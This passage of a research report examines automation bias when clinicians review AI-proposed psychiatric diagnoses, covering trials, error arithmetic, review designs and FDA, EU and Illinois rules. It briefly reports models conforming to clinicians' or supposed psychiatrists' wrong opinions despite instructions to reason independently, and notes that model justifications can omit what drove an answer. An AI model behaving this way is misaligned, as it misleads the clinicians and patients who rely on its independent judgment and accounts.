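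The study's definition of "deferential" can also include physicians who ignored the AI entirely. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5 percent of the time. Each physician saw two or three images with a wrong suggestion, and one who ignored the AI would get all of these wrong about three times in four and be counted as deferential. Random assignment should spread such physicians evenly between the two orders, so they do not explain the increase, but they make it harder to measure.

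Xu and colleagues also report that wrong suggestions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, and conclude that expertise protected them. It probably did to some extent, since medical students deferred to the suggestions more on the same task. However, the physicians were right only 11.5 percent of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a prediction without an explanation helped clinicians most and written explanations helped them least, although the 8-point difference was not statistically significant. Physicians' confidence did match their accuracy more closely when they had explanations.

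### Evidence from psychiatry

The studies described so far come from general medicine, radiology and dermatology. Three experiments are closer to psychiatric diagnosis, though none had psychiatrists review a language model's DSM-5 diagnosis.

In the largest study, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 220 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each clinician chose an antidepressant for hypothetical patients in 17 scenarios. Five scenarios had no recommendation, and the other 12 had one that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had deliberately made a third of these recommendations wrong. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best choice), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

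| Recommendation | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong, all versions | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with four details from the patient's history as the explanation | 0.262 |

Clinicians scored 0.356 on average both with and without recommendations, although following every recommendation would have given them 0.667. Wrong recommendations significantly lowered their scores, while correct ones did not significantly raise them. The clinicians were therefore poor at both rejecting bad advice and using good advice.

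The last row is the most relevant to a system that quotes the patient. The explanation listed facts from the patient's own history, and clinicians who saw it scored 0.262, significantly worse than without any recommendation. Clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation with no explanation scored 0.298. The difference between the two scores is too small to establish that the explanation itself did harm, but it didn't help clinicians notice the error.

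Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those who were not familiar at all. Rejecting nearly all recommendations means rejecting correct ones too, and greater familiarity was associated with less accurate choices.

A 2023 experiment in Canada found a similar problem when psychiatrists believed they knew who had written a text. The 83 psychiatrists, most of them still in training, read notes from four visits by a hypothetical patient with depression and social anxiety disorder, along with a summary of each note and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told half of them that AI had generated the summaries and recommendations, and told the other half that the patient's psychiatrist had written the same text. Some of the summaries left out important information, and some of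 the recommendations contradicted clinical guidelines.

| Average rating (1–5) | Labeled as AI | Labeled as a psychiatrist's |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Correct recommendations | 3.13 | 3.61 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1.75 | 1.86 |

The AI label lowered the ratings of good and bad summaries by about the same amount. Like automation bias, this distrust does not make anyone better at finding the bad summaries. For recommendations, the label had a significant effect only on the correct ones, which is the opposite of what a clinic would want. However, the experiment did not firmly establish that the effect differed between correct and wrong ones.

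The psychiatrists did notice differences in quality, rating correct recommendations 1.57 points higher than wrong ones but correct summaries only 0.65 points higher than faulty ones. The two scales used different questions, so the comparison is rough. Omissions from a summary may be harder to notice than a bad treatment decision, and a system that selects quotations from an interview can make the same kind of omission. The experiment measured only ratings, so it can't show how many psychiatrists would have acted on the wrong information.

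The third experiment used DSM-5 criteria directly. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ADIS, a program that underlines sentences in a child's record and labels them with the DSM-5 criteria for autism. ADIS counts the labeled behaviors and suggests whether the child meets the threshold. It uses BioBERT, a small language model that classifies text and does not write explanations. Twenty-one clinicians, some still in training, each reviewed four real cases, two of them with ADIS.

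Accuracy was 57 percent with ADIS and 67 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect of wrong suggestions depended on training:

| | ADIS correct | ADIS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in training | 68.75% | 0% |
| Fully trained clinicians | 56.25% | 66.67% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the results are alarming for clinicians in training and encouraging for fully trained ones, but both rest on very few decisions. The published percentages imply that those in training got none of four right and the fully trained got four of six. Participants were highly confident whether or not ADIS was correct, so a supervisor could not have used their confidence to find the mistakes.

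### Why a wrong psychiatric label may survive

A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may learn of the error later from a biopsy, but psychiatrists have no equivalent test for depression or generalized anxiety. A colleague's disagreement is weak evidence of an error because clinicians often disagree about depression. The patient's response to treatment is also a weak check. Doctors prescribe the same antidepressants for both disorders, so a patient given the wrong one of these two diagnoses may still improve.

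Even clear feedback may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labeled each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a drug. The physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it.

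The physicians nonetheless gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and judged it more effective for them. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realize this. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people use a treatment mostly where they expect it to work, see recoveries there, and credit the treatment. A psychiatrist gets slower and less certain feedback than these physicians did, about patients who differ in many other ways.

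The written justification adds to the problem. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that almost every kind of explanation has been found to change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. Psychiatric justifications are more persuasive still because their quotations are usually genuine. MAGI's anxiety record, for example, cites "stomach spasms". A reviewer who finds them in the transcript may feel that the check is complete and miss the error, which is counting the spasms as muscle tension.

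A psychiatric record is unusually easy to check for someone who takes the time, because the evidence is in ordinary language, the criteria are public, and the patient is usually available to answer another question. No experiment described here compares psychiatrists with other doctors on equivalent tasks, so it is unknown whether psychiatrists are more prone to automation bias.

### How many errors survive review

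Suppose a system proposes 1,000 diagnoses and 200 of them are wrong. The catch rate is the share of these errors that the reviewer corrects. The reviewer also makes mistakes, and changing 5 percent of the 800 correct diagnoses to wrong ones would add 40 errors.

| Catch rate | System errors that survive | Errors the reviewer adds | Wrong diagnoses after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
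| 20% | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| 45% | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| 67% | 66 | 40 | 106 |
| 90% | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The second and third rows use roughly the rates at which the least and most experienced radiologists were right despite a wrong suggestion. The fourth row uses the figure for fully trained clinicians in the autism study. At a catch rate of 20 percent, the review takes clinicians' time but leaves the number of wrong diagnoses unchanged.

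In general, if e is the system's error rate, c the catch rate and f the share of correct diagnoses that reviewers spoil, review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If the system is wrong 20 percent of the time, the share of errors that reviewers catch has to be more than four times the share of correct diagnoses they spoil. If a better system is wrong only 5 percent of the time, it has to be more than 19 times that share, so reviewers who spoil 5 percent of correct diagnoses would have to catch over 95 percent of the errors to reduce the total number of errors. They would also see only one error in every 20 records, which gives them little practice at spotting errors and makes it easy to become less vigilant.

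The record also limits the catch rate. Suppose 80 of the 200 errors arise because nobody asked an important question or the patient gave a false answer. A reviewer who read the record perfectly would catch the other 120, so the catch rate could not exceed 60 percent unless the reviewer obtained new information.

### Arrangements for review

The strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer can change the interface directly, but accountability also depends on the law. A clinic can choose what the reviewer sees and when.

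The studies give little information about time, so the costs below are estimates. They assume that a clinician needs 15 minutes to read a full transcript and 5 minutes to check the system's record of it.

| Arrangement | Work per record | Hours per 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| Check the system's record only | 5 minutes | 8 |
| Clinician judges first | 15 minutes for the transcript, then 5 | 33 |
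| Evidence before the conclusion | Half a minute for each of 13 judgments | 11 |
| Contrary evidence displayed | 5 minutes, plus 2 for the extra statements | 12 |
| Only flagged cases reviewed, 30 in 100 | 20 minutes for each flagged record | 10 |
| Five seeded errors added | 5 minutes | 9, plus preparation |

**The clinician judges first.** This arrangement takes the most clinician time if the system conducted the interview. If the clinician conducted it, writing down a provisional diagnosis takes only a minute or so. The dermatology study supports this order, which reduced deference. Doraiswamy and Benioff give the same advice after a test at Duke University in which a brain-imaging tool helped radiologists find subtle damage but also raised false alarms.

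Wrong AI advice can sway clinicians even when they make their own judgment first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathologists make an independent assessment before seeing the AI's, and reports an automation bias rate of 7 percent, where automation bias means that wrong advice overturned a correct initial judgment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make its effects worse.

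Whether the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first made little difference to accuracy in a trial with 70 clinicians. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen tested a system in which each gave an opinion and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two. Accuracy was 85 percent when the AI went first, 82 percent when the clinician went first and 75 percent with conventional resources.

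When the clinician went first, the clinician's diagnoses influenced the AI's answer, despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases from this trial, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it went second, but in only 3 percent when it went first.

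*A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* found the same weakness in a more extreme form. GPT-4o had to choose between depression, ADHD and typical development from a child's drawing of a house. It gave the expected answer in all ten trials on its own, but in none of ten after reading five wrong opinions attributed to psychiatrists. Interpreting a drawing is very different from a DSM-5 assessment, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for current diagnostic systems. Even so, a clinic that wants two independent opinions can easily avoid the problem by hiding the clinician's diagnosis from the system until the system has stored its own.

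In an evidence-first review, the reviewer sees the quotations for each criterion and decides whether they are sufficient before seeing the proposed diagnosis. For major depressive disorder, this means 13 judgments. Having to commit to a view on each one should make it harder for the reviewer to overlook a missing exclusion.

Leroy and colleagues describe ADIS as support for clinicians before they decide, but it displays its suggested diagnosis above the list of behaviors. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if clinicians saw the evidence alone. The selection of quotations can also reveal the suggested diagnosis. Someone who reads five remarks about low mood, sleep, guilt, fatigue and appetite will recognize that they were chosen to support a diagnosis of depression.

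**The record displays contrary evidence.** A reviewer who sees only supporting quotations has to search the whole transcript for anything that contradicts them. A system could show both kinds of quotation together, such as "I sleep fine on weekends" next to a statement about lying awake. Xu and colleagues recommend showing conflicting features when a clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's, but they did not test this.

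The closest evidence is the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the synthesis showed where the clinician and the AI disagreed. However, the trial can't separate the effect of showing disagreements from that of a second opinion. The arrangement also depends on the model to find the contrary statements. If the model missed a remark about a past manic episode when it made the diagnosis, it may miss the remark again, and an empty "contrary evidence" field would falsely reassure the clinician.

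**Clinicians review only flagged cases.** This lets them spend 20 minutes on each doubtful record instead of 5 on every record. In the earlier example of 1,000 diagnoses with 200 errors, suppose the system flags 300 records that contain 120 of the errors. If the longer review catches 67 percent of those, it corrects about 80. Reviewers miss the other 40, the unflagged records contain 80 more, and reviewers wrongly change 9 of the 180 correct diagnoses they see. That leaves about 129 wrong diagnoses, compared with 150 if clinicians quickly check every record and catch 45 percent of the errors.

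The advantage depends entirely on how well the flags pick out errors. If the system flagged 300 records at random, they would contain only 60 errors, and about 172 diagnoses would be wrong after review. Current models are not good at detecting when they lack evidence, so 172 may be closer to what a clinic would get today.

A related approach is to hide the AI's advice when the AI is uncertain and let the clinician decide alone. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, this raised clinicians' accuracy from 53 to 62 percent in cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy without AI was 63 percent. However, hiding the advice also increased false negatives. Clinicians may have taken the absence of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error.

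The clinic could plant a few records with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. The trials described above planted errors this way, but as an experiment rather than a routine check. The method takes little reviewing time, and no other arrangement gives the clinic this count.

Planting known errors in the model's output also lets a clinic estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the planted errors and correct 90 real ones, there were about 90 / 0.6 = 150 real errors, so about 60 remain. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. A clinic that plants only wrong symptom counts will overestimate how often its reviewers notice a missing question about mania.

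A test with few seeded errors also gives an imprecise estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. The clinic also has to keep planted diagnoses out of patients' actual files, which it could do by using altered copies of old records.

### Whether two are better than one

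Review can produce more accurate diagnoses than either the clinician or the system alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose each is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients, and their errors are independent. They are then both wrong for only 4 patients and disagree about 32. If the clinician settles 70 percent of the disagreements correctly, about 14 diagnoses are wrong, compared with 20 for either alone. A clinician who always adopts the system's answer also gets 20 wrong, because no disagreements arise to expose the system's errors.

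Experiments support part of this argument. *AI Consilium* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that clinicians do better on average with a language model's help than alone on several diagnostic measures, though the size of the benefit varies and bias in the studies is a substantial concern. The simulation in the AMDP study, where GPT-5.1 settled disagreements between clinicians, suggested that the model and clinicians make partly different errors. In the dermatology study, primary care physicians improved from 11.5 percent correct to about 33 percent with AI.

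It is much less clear that clinicians improve on a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between physicians given access to GPT-4 and those using conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access evidently did not use much of the model's ability. The newer trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI gave clinicians a benefit over conventional resources, but according to *AI Consilium*, clinicians working with AI were still not clearly better than AI alone.

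Some researchers conclude that clinicians should leave certain tasks to AI. Epocrates describes an article arguing that, in five kinds of medical reasoning, AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians working alone or supervising AI. Two of the article's four authors have a commercial interest in autonomous care.

Psychiatric diagnosis is currently a poor candidate for using AI alone. The comparisons that favor AI alone use written cases that have known answers and contain the facts needed to reach them. Neither the model nor the physician can ask the patient anything. A psychiatrist reviewing a real record can ask about past mania, call a relative or order a thyroid test, and could then correct some errors that reading the record would not reveal. None of the trials described here measured how often clinicians do this when they have already been given a complete-looking diagnosis.

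## What the law requires of review and records

Current American and European rules mostly require that clinicians be able to check a proposed diagnosis, rather than requiring evidence that they catch errors. Trials of automation bias show that clinicians who can check a diagnosis may still miss its errors.

### When diagnostic software is a medical device

In the United States, a program's intended use determines whether it is a medical device. The federal definition, reproduced in the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), covers products intended "for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". A program that proposes a DSM-5 diagnosis easily fits this definition. A disclaimer does not necessarily exclude it, because the FDA can infer the intended use from the maker's statements, the product's design or how the maker distributes it.

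In 2016, Congress made an exception for some software that supports professionals' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exception, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
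3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, and its developer can sell it without FDA authorization. If the software fails any of them, the FDA can require a review before sale. The developer must then show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, or supply evidence for a new type of device.

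The FDA has not published a ruling on a design like MAGI's. The table applies the guidance to four possible designs, and the outcomes are inferences from the guidance's text and examples.

| Design | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a transcript and gives a clinician a list of possible diagnoses | Exempt if it also meets criterion 4 | Symptoms are medical information, and a list of options supports the clinician's decision |
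| Analyzes the patient's voice or video | Device | The FDA treats software that diagnoses an illness from recorded speech as analyzing a signal |
| Gives its diagnosis to the patient | Device | The exception covers only recommendations to professionals |
| Raises an alarm about an imminent suicide attempt | Probably a device | The clinician has no time to review the basis |

MAGI would have difficulty qualifying for the exception because its question agent can suggest a diagnosis to the participant during the interview, even though the final report goes to a clinician.

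The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers only one option, if that option is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance gives the example of a program that offers a single diagnosis because the alternatives are "highly improbable". If nobody has asked a depressed patient about mania, bipolar disorder is not highly improbable. *MentalBench* showed that models often choose one diagnosis when the facts fit two, so a developer could not safely let the model decide when only one diagnosis is appropriate.

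The guidance is not binding. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA issued the first version on January 6 without seeking public comment. A corrected version followed on January 29.

### What independent review requires

To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about each patient and any missing or unexpected data. It says clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic, for example by matching a patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. Evidence binding does this for DSM-5 criteria, and an "unknown" label for unasked questions would show which data are missing.

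In the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease can meet the criterion because it identifies the guidelines it uses, explains how the patient matches them, and marks missing information. Software that ranks depression treatments fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify the studies that best match the patient. MAGI's printed anxiety record would probably fail too, because it gives no evidence on two of the six diagnostic criteria and doesn't mark that evidence as missing.

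A third example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the criterion partly because clinicians cannot see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". This requirement is hard to assess for language models, because their justifications can leave out a hint that determined the answer. The guidance does not call for testing whether a justification reflects how the model reached its answer, so a fluent but inaccurate justification could appear to meet the criterion.

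The FDA addresses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission. It reasons that urgency makes the bias worse, so it excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exception. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still has not explained when a decision is time-critical. A psychiatric diagnosis rarely is, but a clinician with five minutes per record may have little more time to check it than one making an urgent decision. In the FDA's examples of acceptable software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training", but the guidance cannot make a clinic provide either.

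The fourth criterion therefore requires that a reviewer be able to check. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need to test usability, which is the closest the criterion comes to requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors. But a usability test could show that clinicians understand the display without including any wrong diagnoses for them to find.

Meeting the criterion also removes the software from FDA oversight, so no regulator checks how many errors reviewers miss before the software is sold. Software that doesn't meet the criterion must satisfy stricter evidence requirements, but the evidence may cover only the software's accuracy. The main Canvas Dx trial, for example, did not measure how often a pediatrician noticed a wrong result.

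### What the FDA has authorized

As of November 2025, the FDA had not authorized any language model to diagnose a mental disorder. In an executive summary that month, the FDA stated that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorized was for mental health uses. That is hard to reconcile with the same document's list of authorized products, which includes autism diagnosis aids, because one such aid, Canvas Dx, uses machine learning. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the official minutes of a meeting that month, avoids this conflict by recording only that none of the devices used generative AI for mental health conditions.

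The FDA has since cleared at least one device that uses a language model, but it is for diabetes. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* describes UpDoc, a prescription tool that records blood sugar, meals and symptoms through conversation. A separate part of the software carries out insulin instructions that a physician has set. The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025, which conflicts with MedTech Dive's September 2026 report that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

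A product can also be on sale without authorization. According to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, Limbic sells Unpacked, a generative AI device, under the FDA's TEMPO pilot program, which lets companies collect much of their evidence after the product goes on sale. A clinic should therefore check the FDA's device database for the product's name and the condition it is authorized to assess.

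### Advice on autonomous diagnosis

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which gives advice but does not make rules, discussed generative AI in mental health on November 6, 2025. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product members considered, a prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression. The FDA then asked about nonprescription versions, including one that would diagnose and treat depression without a professional and another that would do the same for several conditions related to sadness.

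Members considered these versions much riskier. According to the minutes, they agreed that an accurate diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, assessing severity and detecting suicide risk, and that current AI systems cannot do this reliably. Before allowing autonomous diagnosis, they would want high agreement with clinicians, validated methods for ruling out other causes, extensive randomized trials, and a way for the system to stop or involve a person when it is uncertain. The earlier summary is milder, describing agreement on the potential benefits and on the need to understand them better while reducing the risks.

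High agreement with clinicians is an unclear standard for depression, because clinicians had low agreement with each other in the DSM-5 field trials, while MAGI's two psychologists had high agreement. A developer could meet or miss the standard depending on which clinicians the FDA accepted for the comparison.

None of the FDA's questions covered software that proposes a diagnosis for a clinician to approve. Still, some participants doubted that human oversight would work without further rules. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminding users they are dealing with a machine cannot overcome automation bias, and that regulators may need to limit what such systems can do. Another member asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human-in-the-loop" requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, who runs an AI company, replied that regulations must require enough licensed professionals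 for the number of users. Such a rule would give reviewers more time, but it would not show how well they used it.

### A proposal to test for errors

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments are due October 19, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change.

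Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a plan to assess devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, with standardized tests followed by evaluation in more realistic settings. The tests would examine the finished product, not just the model inside it. They could check whether the product expresses false confidence, settles on a diagnosis too early or encourages automation bias. Later steps might include "shadow deployment", which records the device's outputs but hides them from the people providing care.

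Shadow deployment would reveal many of the device's errors, but not how many a reviewer would catch, because no reviewer sees them. A study would have to show clinicians some wrong outputs to measure that, as the trials of automation bias did.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device developers, supports the idea because monitoring can find failures that no earlier study would predict. The argument is weaker for psychiatric diagnosis, where mistakes may go unnoticed. Monitoring would work only if independent clinicians reassessed some of the patients.

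### Logging and oversight in the European Union

The European Union does not exempt diagnostic software because a professional can review its reasoning. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that the manufacturer intends for diagnosis, and such software generally needs an independent assessment before sale. Under the AI Act of 2024, AI systems that are medical devices and need this assessment count as high-risk. Several of the act's duties then affect review and records:

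- **Article 12** requires the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it operated and identify risks.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Those who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article explicitly calls automation bias.
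- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy.
- **Article 26** requires organizations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Article 12 does not specifically require a record of each DSM-5 criterion. A log of when the system ran and which version it used would help investigators trace a software fault, but a clinician also needs the quotations and the unanswered questions to check a diagnosis.

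Article 14 goes further than the American exception by requiring that the system's design address automation bias. But awareness of the bias does not prevent it, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 15 covers only the system's accuracy, not the accuracy of the clinician and system together.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, delayed them until December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the AI Act itself and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by other safety laws. Medical devices belong to the second group under the act's original structure.

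### Illinois's limits on AI in therapy

Some American states regulate the practice of therapy as well as the product. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, took effect on August 1, 2025. Its stated purpose is to ensure that therapy comes from "qualified, licensed, or certified professionals" and to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems".

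Plural Policy's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025) summarizes the bill as introduced. That version allowed licensed professionals to use AI only for permitted purposes, barred them from using it "to make independent therapeutic decisions", and restricted direct interaction between AI and clients. Legislators can amend a bill before passing it, so a clinic should rely on the enacted sections, not this summary.

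A ban on direct interaction would affect MAGI, which questions patients itself, more than a program that reads a psychiatrist's transcript. Whether the act applies to either depends on whether its definition of therapy includes diagnostic work. The state's professional regulator investigates suspected violations and can impose fines of up to $10,000, Southern Illinois Now reports. Requiring a licensed professional makes a qualified person responsible for the decision, but that person may still overlook a missing exclusion criterion.

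### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

The FDA's guidance does not settle who is liable when a clinician approves a wrong diagnosis, and participants at the FDA meeting disagreed about who should be. One member, Dr. Clarkson, said accountability was poorly defined and asked whether it would rest with developers, clinicians or patients. Nicholas Jacobson, who develops a therapy chatbot called Therabot, thought developers should bear the main responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said the organizations that deploy a tool currently tend to carry the liability, because technology companies have no malpractice framework.

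Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned that companies could use FDA authorization of an autonomous device to shield themselves from injured patients' claims.

The American exception for decision support may shift responsibility toward clinicians, since it assumes that they rely on their own judgment. A developer could argue that the clinician had everything needed to find the mistake. The strength of that argument would depend partly on the audit trail. A clinician who approves major depressive disorder when the record clearly marks "past mania: not asked" is in a weak position, but has a better case against the developer if the system recorded the unasked question as a denial. An approval recorded without reasons would make either side's argument harder to prove.

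### Keeping interviews and traces private

A useful audit trail contains a patient's exact words about suicide, drinking or abuse, and often information about relatives. Removing the patient's name may not make the record anonymous, because a quotation about an unusual event can identify someone by itself.

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to most clinics and to companies that handle patient records for them. It gives extra protection to a therapist's separately stored notes on counseling conversations, but not to summaries of symptoms and diagnosis. A trace that lists symptoms beside criteria would probably receive only the ordinary protection for medical records.

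European data protection law treats health information as a special category and requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A clinic must therefore justify how long it stores full interviews, even though the AI Act sets a minimum period for logs. It could keep the quotations and criterion judgments with the patient's medical record and delete the recordings sooner, but a later reviewer could not then check for statements the system left out.

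A diagnostic system needs rules on who can read an interview and whether the developer can reuse it. In Therabot's trial, for example, staff read all of the messages for safety, and Jacobson's team stored them on HIPAA-compliant servers and did not use them to train the model. A clinic that restricts access to protect privacy also has to decide who may search many patients' records for repeated errors.
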